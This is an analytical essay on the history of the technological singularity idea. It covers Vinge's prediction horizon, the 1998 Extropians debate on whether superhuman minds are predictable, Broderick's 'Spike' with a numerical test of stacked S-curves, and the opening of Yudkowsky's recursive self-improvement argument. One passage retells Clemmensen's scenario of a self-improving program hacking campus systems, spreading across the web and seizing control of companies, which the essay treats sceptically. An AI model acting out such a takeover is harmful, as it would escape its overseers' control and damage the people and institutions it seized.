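Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, set out the idea as a forecast. He wrote the essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored that March. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the human era to end shortly afterwards. He saw four routes:

- Computers could "wake up" with more than human intelligence.
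- A large computer network, together with its users, could wake up as a single superhuman being.
- The link between a person and a computer could become so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists could find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge called the work on networks and on links between people and computers Intelligence Amplification. He thought it was probably easier than AI because it starts with humans, in whom evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He recommended research on teams of humans and computers, including letting them enter chess tournaments, and on computers that people could use without sitting at a desk.

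He was also more confident because there were several routes, any one of which would be enough. This is weaker support than it looks, because by his own account the first three all depend largely on continued improvement in computer hardware. If that improvement fell short, most of the routes could fail together.

To explain why a greater intelligence would change so much, Vinge compared three speeds of problem-solving. Animals adapt and sometimes invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can imagine the results of an action before taking it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would create a world as different from our past as we are from the lower animals. This is an analogy rather than a derivation, as Vinge more or less admitted when he wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" for what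 comes afterwards.

Vinge suggested that science-fiction writers felt the effect first. Those who tried to be scientifically careful found "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most diligent extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. Even an empire confined to the solar system seemed to lie beyond the wall.

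The wall depends on Vinge's distinction between two kinds of superhuman mind. A *weakly superhuman* mind is a human-level mind running at high speed, while a *strongly superhuman* mind thinks in ways that no increase in speed would produce. He asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast and to consider whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumed only the weak kind.

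He suggested that strong superhumanity might involve minds that communicate at widely varying speeds, some far faster than speech or writing. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. He argued that our ideas of good and evil would not fit such beings, even if they were kind, because those ideas assume isolated, unchanging minds with slow connections between them.

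Vinge also considered how the forecast might fail. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, a minority of the participants thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could leave the machines short of the brain's power by a factor of ten billion. In that case, he wrote, hardware would stop improving early in the 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and no machine would ever wake up. People would probably see this as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

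### The argument and its weaker form

Vinge had said elsewhere that things would be "completely unknowable" after the Singularity, and several commenters in Hanson's September 1998 debate took this literally. Vinge answered with the two claims to which he had reduced his position. Neither requires a curve that turns vertical, and the second describes later progress only as "qualitatively less understandable". In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", "though he for some reason still likes to use that word".

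Many people on the Extropians list went on using the stronger version. Written out in full, it needs four premises:

1. Minds far more intelligent than any human will exist.
2. Those minds will decide most of what happens from then on.
3. Their decisions will depend on thoughts that humans cannot have.
4. Nobody can forecast a decision without following the thoughts behind it.

If all four are true, human forecasts of the world after the Singularity fail. Almost nobody in the debate challenged the first.

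Michael Nielsen doubted that superintelligent machines would take over every area in which humans care about being in charge. He pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for President, and that humans and bacteria both have good claims to be the dominant species on Earth because they mostly compete for different things. If machines wanted something that people do not use, large parts of human life could go on much as before and be no harder to predict. Vinge liked the bacteria example and agreed that humans and machines might live side by side, adding that the machines might even prefer the surface of a neutron star. But he worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might be stuck in our territory, and that they would be enough to upset human plans.

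In asking what would count as a Singularity, Nick Bostrom separated three ideas, *verticality*, *superintelligence* and *unpredictability*. He was not convinced that the third follows from the other two. He stressed that unpredictability is a very strong claim, because it means that we cannot know anything about the later world, not just that we know little about it now. If that were so, nobody would have a reason to try to make the Singularity turn out well, because nobody could tell how any present action would affect it.

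This shows that people cannot hold the strong claim and also give advice, though it does not prove that the future is predictable, since a true belief can have unwelcome consequences. In practice, Vinge did not believe in total unpredictability either, because his essay gives advice. He compared humanity to someone about to start an avalanche, who can choose the first push, though he conceded that the right push may not be clear. In 1998 he added that if the change came slowly, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death".

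### Whether a greater mind would be beyond understanding

Robin Hanson focused on the claim that superhumans would have thoughts we could not understand. Vinge had said that posthumans would be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a goldfish's. Hanson replied that this comparison assumes a single ladder of intelligence on which no creature can understand anything much above it. A goldfish does not understand people because it does not seem to understand anything in the abstract. Humans gained abstract understanding when they acquired general language, which lets them state and combine almost any kind of idea.

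His second example was computers. Some very stupid programs can work with nearly anything if a person explains it to them in enough detail, and CYC, a long-running project to give a computer common sense, needed less detailed explanations. If that kind of generality is enough, Hanson saw little reason why a superhuman could not explain itself to us, or why we could not work out the necessary concepts ourselves. He cited how much physicists had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought, and pointed out that groups already understand and manage things that no single member could. He thought our view of the future fades "into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at a wall.

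Damien Sullivan argued for the same position from the theory of computation. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any procedure that a computer can. On this view, a superhuman differs from a human as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with four kilobytes, while a human differs from a goldfish more as a computer differs from a wristwatch. Sullivan concluded that a broad-minded person could understand anything a superhuman could do, "given time and data", though he acknowledged that he might never know if he was wrong.

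The condition about time matters, as chess shows. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. A clerk working through the same program by hand, at one position a second, would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its play, and might still not see why the move was good. So Hanson and Sullivan could be right that humans can follow a superhuman in principle, and Vinge could still be right that they cannot do so in time to make a forecast. *Re: The Singularity*, a message to the list defending the view that superhumans would be understandable, accepts this. It compares the human to an old processor trying to crack codes that a much newer one changes every day. The old processor would eventually crack a code, but by then the code would have changed.

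Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still intuitively leaned towards the strong claim, but a more level-headed view had become increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He observed that much of human thinking is unconscious. A superhuman might likewise have a conscious part no deeper than a person's, which makes decisions using the results of a vast number of unconscious processes. It would seem to us much like a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

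A mind like that would be easier to picture, but not necessarily easier to predict. People already struggle to predict a colleague whose hunches are better than theirs, and the colleague often can't explain those hunches.

Sullivan thought that superhuman minds of a sort had arrived long ago. He had heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, and the companies that make them are run by people who rely on more processing than any human could do. In his message, which Finney and colleagues preserve, he also distinguished the horizon from economic growth. If human beings dissolved into an "inhuman soup of thinking abilities", no novelist could tell stories about it, but an economist might record only a modest rise in output. The comparison with companies supports Hanson more than Vinge. Outsiders predict a great deal about Boeing without understanding its aircraft,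 largely because they know roughly what the company is trying to do.

### Predicting without understanding

The premise that forecasting requires following another mind's thoughts is the weakest of the four, and chess provides a simple counterexample. A beginner watching Deep Blue play another beginner in 1997 could have predicted that the machine would win, even though he could not have predicted its next move. He needed to know only that the machine was much better at chess and was playing to win.

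In the collection by Finney and colleagues, Hal Finney argued that humans might predict some simple things about posthumans while missing nearly everything about their mental lives. He was answering the claim, often made, that we will have no idea what posthumans are doing, just as ants have no idea what we are doing. Finney replied that insects do have a model of the world, even if they do not understand it. Butterflies avoid large animals, which protects them from people with nets. Lice, fleas and cockroaches thrive alongside humans. These insects' models work because they cover only the parts of human behaviour that matter to the insect.

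The example is less reassuring than Finney made it sound. Insects acquired their rules by natural selection, after enormous numbers of individuals without them had died. The rules also fail when humans do something new. A butterfly's fear of large animals does not protect it from insecticide, or from a plan to build houses on its meadow.

Nielsen began by defining prediction as giving different probabilities to different outcomes. Before the American presidential election of 1996, for example, nobody was certain who would win, but the evidence strongly favoured Bill Clinton over Bob Dole. Predictions about a world run by machines might be much less reliable, but they would still be useful if they ruled out some possibilities.

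Physics and the theory of computation rule out several possibilities. Einstein's special theory of relativity implies that faster-than-light signals could carry messages into the past, which is one of the reasons physicists reject such signals. Nielsen's most unusual example was a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, in which the task is to find the output of a network of simple logical switches. This is easy given the whole network. In the succinct version, the solver gets only a short description of the network, which can be exponentially larger than the description, so adding a few lines to the description can double the work.

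Nielsen wrote that computer scientists had proved this problem cannot be solved efficiently, even on a quantum computer. They have proved this for ordinary computers but not for quantum computers, though most specialists expect the same result there. The existing proof applies to anyone using an ordinary computer, so it would limit a superintelligence using one as much as it limits us.

Vinge had once suggested that after the Singularity people could attain any goal they could state and objectively measure, but he agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could attain. Nielsen conceded that his constraints were "arguably not so interesting". He was unsure whether anyone could say much about future societies, given how badly forecasters do with the present one.

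In the election example, the voters knew the names on the ballot. According to *Re: The Singularity*, Vinge had a different kind of ignorance in mind, "being unable to imagine possibilities at all". People in 1898 could not say how 1998 would turn out, but that was an ordinary failure of prediction. Nielsen's method still works in Vinge's case, because a physical limit rules out outcomes whether or not anyone has thought of them. But a forecaster who cannot list the possibilities cannot assign them probabilities, so he can say little beyond what the limits rule out.

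### A horizon that moves

In September 1997, a member of the list defined the Singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom replied, in *Re: Black Goo*, that a Singularity defined this way would be relative to a particular observer at a particular moment. If he found a way to predict something meaningful about the future of intelligence, he argued, the Singularity would not happen for him, even if everybody else saw change accelerate immensely and computing power explode.

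Alexander Chislenko was most attracted to the feature that Bostrom had presented as a defect. He preferred the name "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer, many possible points of entry and an "ever-elusive position". He thought the Singularity had already arrived for most people, because they had no working model of the society around them. A future with more machines would confuse them about as much as the present did, though it would move faster. Chislenko expected periods of rapid growth in many areas rather than a single date on which development would break. During these periods, events would move too fast for unaided humans to follow, but research groups with better tools might understand the whole system more accurately than anyone had before.

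Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, went further and argued that people become more intelligent as they approach the horizon, and so see farther ahead. In his view, they always regard their own level as human and the next one up as superhuman, so the Singularity "is ALWAYS in the future" and nobody ever reaches it.

Finney and colleagues include Vinge's answer of 19 September 1998, in which he agreed that a person who became greater than human would rightly see a horizon, but kept the word "singularity" for two reasons. First, ordinary human flexibility was enough to cope with earlier technological horizons, while he expected this change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. Second, he thought that calling it a horizon implies that the same traveller arrives on the other side. A human embryo develops continuously into a child, but it would be odd to describe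 the child as an embryo that has seen over its horizon. If minds can split, merge and change size, "us" may not be the right word for whoever arrives.

This reply keeps the word but changes the subject. Lorrey and Chislenko were discussing what an observer can foresee, and Vinge answered with a claim about whether the observer survives. That claim belongs to the Transcension, and a perfectly accurate forecast could include it. Vinge had written such a forecast in a 1996 essay, which he appended to his replies. He imagined a worldwide system of billions of linked minds that would share knowledge as bacteria exchange genes, combine into large selves for hard problems, and divide again afterwards. The losers of a competition would remain part of it. He introduced this, with a joke at his own expense, as one "possible flavor of unknowability".

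### What a person in 1998 could infer

The horizon depends on the observer, so a fair test must specify who is observing. The observer here is a well-read person in 1998 who assumes that a superintelligence will appear on Earth some decades later and wants to know what it will do.

She can be confident that the speed of light will limit the machine. Nothing it does can affect the nearest star, Proxima Centauri, in less than about 4.2 years, and nobody on Earth can see the result for another 4.2. The speed of light also constrains the machine's design. A signal that follows the Earth's surface needs at least 67 milliseconds to reach the far side. Vinge gives the example of a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, to which 67 milliseconds would seem like eighteen and a half hours. Even someone who can't share such a mind's thoughts can therefore predict that it must either fit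 into a small space or consist of parts that do most of their thinking separately.

Other predictions depend on what goals a superintelligence has. Bostrom predicted with "a reasonable degree of confidence" that a superintelligence would expand into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. That follows if more matter and energy would help it achieve its goals, as they would for many goals. A machine whose only goal was to finish one modest task might not expand. Vinge had suggested that advanced civilisations might be too strange for us to interact with, which would explain why astronomers see no sign of any. Bostrom rejected this because he expected such civilisations to spread visibly. Vinge came to think that self-destruction would explain the silence better.

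Bostrom also expected that if several superintelligences competed, economic reasoning would predict part of their behaviour. But he suspected there might be only one, and no one in 1998 could settle the question.

She can infer very little about the machine's aims from its intelligence. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to see why anyone would build one. He expected the machine to have its makers' values unless they made a serious mistake, and he proposed listing the values that influential people were likely to hold and working out where each would lead. To use this method in 1998, she would have to know who would build the machine, what they would want and whether they would succeed in making the machine want the same things.

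All of that information concerns the choices and competence of human beings some decades ahead, not the contents of a superhuman mind. Those choices and that competence are hard to predict for ordinary reasons. This part of her ignorance is Hanson's fog, which could clear as the builders and their methods became known.

Even if she knew the machine's aim, she might not be able to predict how it would achieve it. Suppose she learned that it would fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom admitted that she might still be unable to calculate which arrangement of matter would do that, or to imagine what it would be like to live there. Vinge's milder claim, that progress would become qualitatively harder to understand, fits this case well.

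## The Spike: Damien Broderick's version

Vinge's horizon is a limit on what people can foresee. Damien Broderick, an Australian critic and novelist, accepted that limit and tried to explain it with a graph. On his graph, progress rises slowly for tens of thousands of years, bends upwards in recent centuries and then climbs almost vertically. He called the steep part "the Spike", and in 1997 he published one of the first books about the Singularity for general readers.

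### The author and his book

Broderick (1944–2025) came from Melbourne. In an interview, Locus' *Damien Broderick* (2005), he recalled that his father feared science fiction would turn him into an atheist, and added, "Luckily, he was right!" He had attended a Jesuit school and a junior seminary before choosing university over the priesthood. SF Encyclopedia's *Broderick, Damien* lists a doctorate on the semiotics of fiction and science, dozens of novels, anthologies and critical studies, and his death in Castelo Branco, Portugal, on 19 April 2025. In Black Gate's obituary, *Damien Broderick, April 22, 1944* (2025), the critic Rich Horton remembers him as a "rather iconoclastic" science writer interested in very speculative ideas, including paranormal powers.

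In December 1996, about halfway through writing *The Spike*, Broderick told the Extropians list that he preferred "Spike" to "Singularity" because it was shorter and easier for people who were not physicists or mathematicians. Reed published the book in Australia the next year as *The Spike: Accelerating into the Unimaginable Future*. Tor published a revised edition in New York in 2001 with a calmer subtitle, *How Our Lives Are Being Transformed by Rapidly Advancing Technologies*.

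Open Road Media's publisher page, *Damien Broderick*, calls the book an Australian popular-science bestseller but gives no sales figures. Macmillan's *The Spike* quotes a Melbourne newspaper calling the book "a crash course to a wonderful, frightening world" and notes that it made the New York Public Library's list of books for teenagers. Publishers Weekly's review, *The Spike*, suggests the book might bring the debate to a wider audience but calls its vocabulary too technical for the average reader.

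The extropians had a different complaint. In *Review of "The Spike"*, Yudkowsky (1997) objected that Broderick kept describing life after the Singularity in human terms, when people ought to be working out how to get there. He called it "a fine book" that was "wrong, of course", as any book about the future must be. About six pages of the book cover Yudkowsky's own ideas. Broderick had expressed horror at his suggestion of tinkering with children's brains, and Yudkowsky had spent "a frantic day" writing a reply on the ethics of it. He did not believe Broderick was as shocked as he pretended to be, because Broderick had been on the list too long.

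### Where the curve bends

In the opening of the 2001 edition, which the bookseller ValoreBooks reproduces, Broderick explains his graph of a quantity that doubles at regular intervals. Ten doublings multiply it about a thousandfold, and growing from 1,000 to 2,000 takes no longer than growing from 1 to 2. He writes that the curve "roars straight up some time after 2030 and before 2100". Mathematically, he is claiming a vertical *asymptote*, a date that the curve approaches while rising past every finite value.

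The graph does not support that claim. A quantity with a fixed doubling time grows exponentially, so its curve never goes straight up, and no date on it is special. On ordinary graph paper, the last doubling always fills the top half of the page. Extending the graph by a few more doublings flattens the old bend and produces a new one further to the right.

Broderick partly conceded this when Max More told the list that he expected a swell, not a spike. In *That swell spike*, Broderick (2001) answered that the difference was "a matter of perspective". He had sketched several technological curves that stay fairly flat for thousands of years, and on that scale a change that feels like a swell to the people living through it looks like a spike. That is correct, but it makes the Spike depend on the timescale of the graph.

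Broderick had gone further three years earlier, in *Spike or Swell* (May 1998). He wrote that the key idea was only that exponential change creates a horizon, and that "like all horizons, the Spike will recede as we approach it." He did not expect a rupture overnight, or even within a year. An asymptote, however, stays at a fixed date as the curve approaches it. In messages like this one, "the Spike" is another name for Vinge's prediction horizon.

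### One S-curve after another

Broderick's argument for something stronger starts from an obvious objection, that no technology improves for ever. A typical technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly while engineers learn to use it, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. Vacuum tubes followed this curve, and transistors replaced them.

Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, credits the answer to a talk Vinge gave to computer professionals in San Diego in February 1995. Vinge agreed that each technology saturates, but said that what people experience as steady progress is usually "a superposition of saturating curves", with one technology continuing the progress as another levels off. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, still drew improvements in hardware as a line on top of the curves of individual technologies.

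Vinge also mentioned that the number of machines on the internet was growing by 30 per cent a month, and Broderick repeats Vinge's view that this could go on for a long time. It could not have, because growth of 30 per cent a month multiplies the number of machines by 23 each year. Starting from about five million machines, the internet would have had one for every person on Earth in little more than two years. The example shows why the argument depends on a supply of new curves.

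Broderick added the name, the picture and a greater emphasis on the curve that the S-curves form together. Hal Finney complained in March 2002 that the word "spike" suggested a rapid rise followed by an equally rapid fall. Broderick replied that audiences always asked about this and that it was the term's main drawback. But it gave him an opening to describe a series of S-curves that level off, and a "second order curve" that shoots up through them and off the top of the graph.

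### Testing the claim with numbers

Whether that second-order curve has an asymptote depends on how long each S-curve lasts. Suppose that every new technology takes 20 years to saturate and multiplies capability by ten in that time. After a century, five technologies have raised capability 100,000-fold, which is growth of about 12 per cent a year, or a doubling every six years. This growth is only exponential, so it can continue for any number of centuries without reaching infinity.

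Now suppose that each S-curve lasts half as long as the one before.

| S-curve | How long it lasts | Years elapsed at its end | Capability (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 years | 30 | 100 |
| 3 | 5 years | 35 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 2.5 years | 37.5 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 15 months | 38.75 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 2 weeks | 39.96 | 10 billion |
| 20 | 20 minutes | just under 40 | 100 billion billion |

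The durations 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on never add up to more than 40, so infinitely many S-curves fit into 40 years. At the end of each curve, with *r* years left before year 40, capability is (40/*r*)^3.32. This growth is hyperbolic, like 1/(T − t) but steeper, so in this case Broderick's asymptote is real and falls at year 40.

Any fixed fraction below one, not just a half, gives a finite date, because the total is the first duration divided by one minus the fraction. If each S-curve lasts 90 per cent as long as the last, the total is 200 years. But durations that keep getting shorter don't always have a finite total. If they run 20, 10, 6.7, 5, 4 years and so on, with the hundredth lasting a hundredth as long as the first, their sum grows without limit. About 83 such curves would fit into the first century, which would be bewildering to live through, but there would be no date by which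 infinitely many had passed.

So Broderick's argument requires each generation of technology to shorten the time needed to produce the next by at least some fixed fraction. In the example with halving, a tenfold gain in capability has to double the speed of the whole process of having the idea, testing it, building the factory and persuading people to use the product. Better computers speed up chip design far more than they speed up pouring concrete for the chip plant. If one year of every cycle cannot be shortened, the cycles shrink towards one year and no further. Capability then rises tenfold a year, far faster than anything in history, but the growth is again exponential and has no asymptote.

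There also has to be another technology to find each time. Broderick saw this problem. He expected the many trained people in well-funded laboratories to come up with a further advance, but only if one exists and is within their reach.

Physics rules out a literal asymptote in any case. In the table's sequence, the thirty-fifth S-curve would last 37 milliseconds, so a technology would rise and become obsolete before a signal could reach the other side of the Earth. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) considers a similar series, in which machines design faster machines. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into four years, but Chalmers adds that known physics does not allow the process to continue indefinitely. Durations could still shrink for long enough, say through ten or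 fifteen curves, to change everything before they reach a minimum.

Some writers on very long-term history think that historical periods really have been getting shorter. Science 2.0's *Technological singularity, inflection or a mix of both* describes a pattern it attributes to the astronomer Carl Sagan, in which life began storing information in DNA about 5 billion years ago, in brains about 5 million years ago and in artefacts about 5,000 years ago. Each period began a thousand times closer to the present than the one before. The next would therefore start on a scale of 5 years and the one after it on a scale of two days, which the article says "obviously will not happen". *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* divides each of the three periods into about six S-curves, each roughly three times as fast as the last. Six threefold increases in speed multiply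 to 729, close to the factor of a thousand in Sagan's pattern.

Broderick's argument requires this pattern, but three rounded dates are weak evidence for it. The dates are also counted back from today, so the series automatically appears to converge on the present, just as a similar list made in 1700 could have appeared to converge on 1700.

### How far Broderick trusted the trend

Broderick was more sceptical about exponential curves than his title suggests. He observed that people often fit an exponential to their data because it is the simplest thing to try after a straight line. The points on a graph of computing power are also not independent, since each company aims to beat its last chip by a certain amount. He scored claims from 1 to 10 for "bogosity", his measure of wishful thinking and balderdash. The flat Earth got 10 and cold fusion about 9. The rise of science towards a Singularity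 got 5, as did near-future nanotechnology and parapsychology. Broderick was more open to fringe ideas than most scientists are.

His main test case was the hunt for large prime numbers. In 1951 an early computer found one with 79 digits. The record in September 1996 had 378,632 digits, and by June 1999 a project that pooled the spare time of volunteers' computers had found one with more than two million. Broderick concluded that the trend was "in fact speeding up". Yet he also reported that the records formed "a remarkably straight line" on a logarithmic plot. Such a line means that the number of digits was doubling at regular intervals, which is evidence for an exponential and against an asymptote.

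Broderick passed on an estimate that there was nearly an 80 per cent chance of finding a three-million-digit prime by November 2001. The project found one that month, with about four million digits. In the series he chose, the record had grown roughly tenfold in the five years up to 2001, but the next tenfold increase, to 41 million digits, took 23 years, until October 2024. This is not a direct measure of computing power, because longer numbers take disproportionately more work to test.

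Broderick relied on Daniel Clemmensen, a systems expert from the same circle, for the case that a Spike was close. Clemmensen argued that progress is exponential between thresholds such as the invention of printing, and that each threshold makes the exponential steeper. He expected that one would soon let us generate the equivalent of further thresholds in rapid succession. He admitted that this was an analogy and "not actually a mathematical singularity", but thought change would be too fast for the difference to matter in practice.

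Clemmensen also argued that nobody should believe a predicted date a decade in advance, including his own, because most of the necessary progress will happen in the last year. Broderick found this persuasive. The premise is true of the halving series, where capability is about 100 ten years before the end and about 200,000 one year before it, but not of the series with equal durations, where only about a tenth of the growth up to any date happens in the final year. Even for the halving series, the conclusion does not follow. Someone who knew that the first two curves lasted 20 and 10 years, and that the pattern would hold, could calculate the final date decades ahead. The difficulty is that a forecaster cannot tell from two or three curves whether the pattern will hold. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, from the 1998 debate, Broderick said that estimates of the Spike's date and even of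 its slope "remain elusive".

### Four futures without a Spike

If the slope is uncertain, it makes sense to consider several futures. Broderick did so in his 2000 paper "Tearing Toward the Spike", which starts with ways a Spike might fail to happen.

The simplest is a catastrophe, such as nuclear war or an asteroid impact, which could end technical progress along with the people making it. Broderick took these dangers seriously but thought humanity would probably survive in the medium term. He also allowed for less dramatic failures, such as governments suppressing molecular assemblers as too dangerous.

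Another possibility is steady change. Most people assume in daily life that the future will be much like the present, which Broderick regarded as a comforting illusion. In a more thoughtful version, poor countries grow richer, the population levels off at around 10 billion and life settles down. He doubted that too, because change in the last century had not been slow. The excerpts from his book describe one such forecast, a 1996 US Air Force study that consulted more than 2,000 people and filled 3,300 pages with six versions of the year 2025. The most futuristic, "Digital Cacophony", had exponential technological change, artificial organs and virtual reality, but no superhuman minds. Broderick complained that it was "not a terribly bold vision".

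Machines might also reach the human level and stop there. Broderick argued that natural selection has not produced a superintelligent variety of human in the last 100,000 years, so there may be some structural reason why brains go no further than an Einstein. He thought it more likely that researchers would find ways round such obstacles. Evolution has worked under restrictions that engineers do not share, such as the width of the birth canal and the amount of food a brain consumes. And a machine that never became cleverer than a person could still be copied and run faster, so progress would not necessarily return to ordinary rates.

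In the last of the four futures, the environment declines so badly that progress stops. Billions of people begin to consume as heavily as the rich countries, burn dirty coal and drive a billion more cars. Broderick considered a terrible decade or two quite possible. He saw cleaner manufacturing as the best hope of avoiding this future, so he rejected the view of some Green activists that technical fixes are a distraction.

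### Seven roads to the Spike

The other seven items on the list are ways a Spike could begin. The most direct is an AI that reaches the human level and then improves its own design. Broderick's book gives Vinge's reason for expecting the second step soon after the first: "What do you build five months after that?" The physicist Roger Penrose had argued that no ordinary computer could be truly intelligent, because the brain exploits some undiscovered physics. Vinge answered that if so, engineers could learn to exploit it too, perhaps a few decades later. Broderick considered the AI route the most important. He told Locus in 2005 that computers, more than biotechnology, would make it possible to raise intelligence above the human level. He added that this "assumes we'll have adequate software", a large assumption that graphs of hardware progress cannot support.

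People could instead improve their own brains by connecting them to computers. Broderick mentioned the engineer Kevin Warwick, who had a chip implanted in his arm in 1998. Broderick expected that implants would eventually be able to read the brain's signals and write new ones. But he thought that researchers who understood the brain that well would soon reproduce its methods in a machine, so this approach would also lead to self-improving AI.

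Connecting brains to machines might lead to uploading if it turned out to be easier than building minds from scratch. In *Racing toward the spike* (2004), which reuses a passage from the 2000 paper, Broderick says the speed of the move into cyberspace depends on the cost of copying people and running the copies. He took the economics from Robin Hanson, who thought people would very likely make huge numbers of cheap copies and expected the typical copy to earn barely enough to pay for its own computing. Such uploading multiplies workers without making any of them cleverer, but it could still shorten the S-curves, because a laboratory could copy its best researcher a thousand times.

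For the route through the internet, Clemmensen imagined an MIT student who connects a decision-making program to a store of knowledge at two in the morning. He has the combined system improve itself, then his operating system, then his hacking tools. By four he has taken over the campus computers, by six he is running on the whole web, and by the end of the trading day he controls several companies on the New York Stock Exchange. Hanson called this "wishful thinking", because computers had been joining the internet for years with no sign of a takeoff.

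Broderick very much doubted that a Spike would start like this, though he would not rule it out. The story is weakest in its early steps. Optimising a program might make it several times faster, but each further attempt has less waste to remove. The gains level off in an S-curve, with no new curve to continue the growth. Clemmensen had also defined intelligence for his purposes as the ability to design better hardware *and* software, and the student has no time to build any hardware.

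Nanotechnology was the route Drexler had made famous. Engineers would progress from microscopic machines carved in silicon to assemblers, and then to self-copying desktop factories. These factories would remove much of the delay in building things, the part of the cycle that faster thinking shortens least. Broderick expected at least the early stages within a couple of decades. His score of 5 for bogosity shows how unsure he was of the rest, and he quoted Drexler's 1988 warning that the field would attract "flaky thinkers".

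Biotechnology would begin with the human genome, go on to cures and longer lives, and end in people with enhanced abilities. Its advantage is that the molecular machines it needs already exist in cells. Broderick pointed out that it would need vast computing power just to work out how proteins fold, and he did not expect it to bypass the other technologies. It also fits his curve badly, because a child with an improved brain needs about twenty years to grow up and become a scientist, and no amount of progress in genetics will reduce that to ten, then five, then two and a half.

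The seventh road is deliberate construction. Yudkowsky had declared that the Singularity would happen when people went out and made it happen, and he planned to do so by writing a seed AI. Broderick enjoyed the bravado and took the plan seriously enough to list it separately, although technically it differs from the first road only in that someone is determined to pursue it.

Most of Broderick's seven roads merge, so they are not seven independent chances. He expected augmentation to turn into AI, and nanotechnology and biotechnology to need powerful computers. The list also has little bearing on his asymptote. Each road describes how one very steep S-curve might begin, but none includes a reason why the next curve should be shorter by a fixed fraction. Self-improving AI comes closest to providing one, because the AI produced in each cycle does the work of the next.

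### Blackford's objection

Every road depends on the assumption that people will take it if they can. Russell Blackford, an Australian philosopher and critic who had written a short book about Broderick's fiction, questioned this, arguing that a society may decide against something it is able to do. His example was a crewed flight to Mars. When Americans walked on the Moon in 1969, a graph of the top speed of human travel would have looked very like a spike. Enthusiasts expected astronauts on Mars within a couple of decades, but governments decided that the trip was not worth the money.

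Broderick replied that going to Mars brings no immediate commercial benefit, whereas the technologies leading to the Spike do. A company that makes a faster chip or a better drug can sell it next year and use the money to develop its successor, so these technologies can advance even if nobody wants a Spike or has heard of one.

This answer works well for the early part of the curve, as the history of computing shows, but less well for the later part. Airlines could sell tickets for supersonic flights, but few passengers would pay enough, governments restricted the noise, and Concorde stopped flying in 2003 without a successor. Many countries banned human cloning before anyone had managed it, although there would have been customers. Uploading and brain implants in healthy people could meet the same kind of resistance. Blackford's objection therefore adds another condition for the Spike but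 does not refute it. Each new technology must pay for itself and win permission, and the time this takes must shrink along with everything else, even though faster chips do not speed up parliaments and courts.

### "Terrible Angels"

Broderick returned to the subject in an essay about science fiction, written for an issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted to Chalmers's article on the Singularity. Awret (2012) explains in *Introduction* that the journal had asked for more than 20 commentaries over two issues, on a topic that few philosophers had discussed.

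Broderick (2012), in *Terrible Angels*, begins gloomily. The bright cities that earlier futurists promised have not arrived. Instead he sees the ruins of the World Trade Center, broken power plants in Iraq, the last Space Shuttle on its way to a museum and economies close to disaster. Then he suggests that this "dull headache reality" might be only "a momentary blip" in a curve that is still remaking the future. He still pictures the curve as a series of S-curves that accelerate upwards, each taking over as the one before flattens, but he now introduces it with "What if". He ends the thought with the prediction horizon, saying that if the curve is real, nobody can name the next Chernobyl in advance and all we can see ahead is "opacity".

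Broderick also recalled G. Harry Stine, an engineer and writer who used trend curves in 1961 to accuse science fiction of being too conservative. When Broderick asked him about this in 1996, Stine replied that science fiction was *still* too conservative. Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, quoted Stine's challenge to his colleagues to look at the curves, but by 2012 Broderick was describing Stine's projections as wildly optimistic and wrong.

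Stine's answer is funny because no failure could have changed his mind, and the "momentary blip" could be just as hard to disprove. Someone who believes in stacked S-curves can treat any slowdown as the flat top of one curve just before the next begins. The idea is testable only if its supporters say in advance how long a pause may last before it counts as evidence against them. The halving series sets such a limit, since each curve must last half as long as the one before, but Broderick never committed himself to a series with specific numbers.

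## The Singularity as a self-improving machine

Yudkowsky was more willing than Broderick to give numbers. In November 1996 he told the Extropians list that computing power would reach infinity four years after machines matched human researchers. Over the next few years he moved from this calculation about chips to a theory about software, in which a program of modest ability becomes superhuman by repeatedly rewriting itself. Both ideas come from Good's "intelligence explosion" of 1965, but either could be true without the other.

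### Infinity in four years

The argument starts from Moore's Law, the observation that chip makers double the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. People on the list usually treated this as a doubling of computing speed. Human engineers had produced every doubling so far, and a new chip did not make their brains run faster. Yudkowsky asked what would happen once artificial intelligences did the research and ran on the chips they designed. He answered in an essay, "Staring into the Singularity", which Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity*, announced to the list on 18 November. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes the central lines, which amount to this:

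1. The machines reach human level. After two years of work they have doubled the speed of their chips, and so of their own thinking.
2. They now fit two years of work into one calendar year, so the next doubling takes one year.
3. The doublings after that take six months, three months, six weeks and so on.

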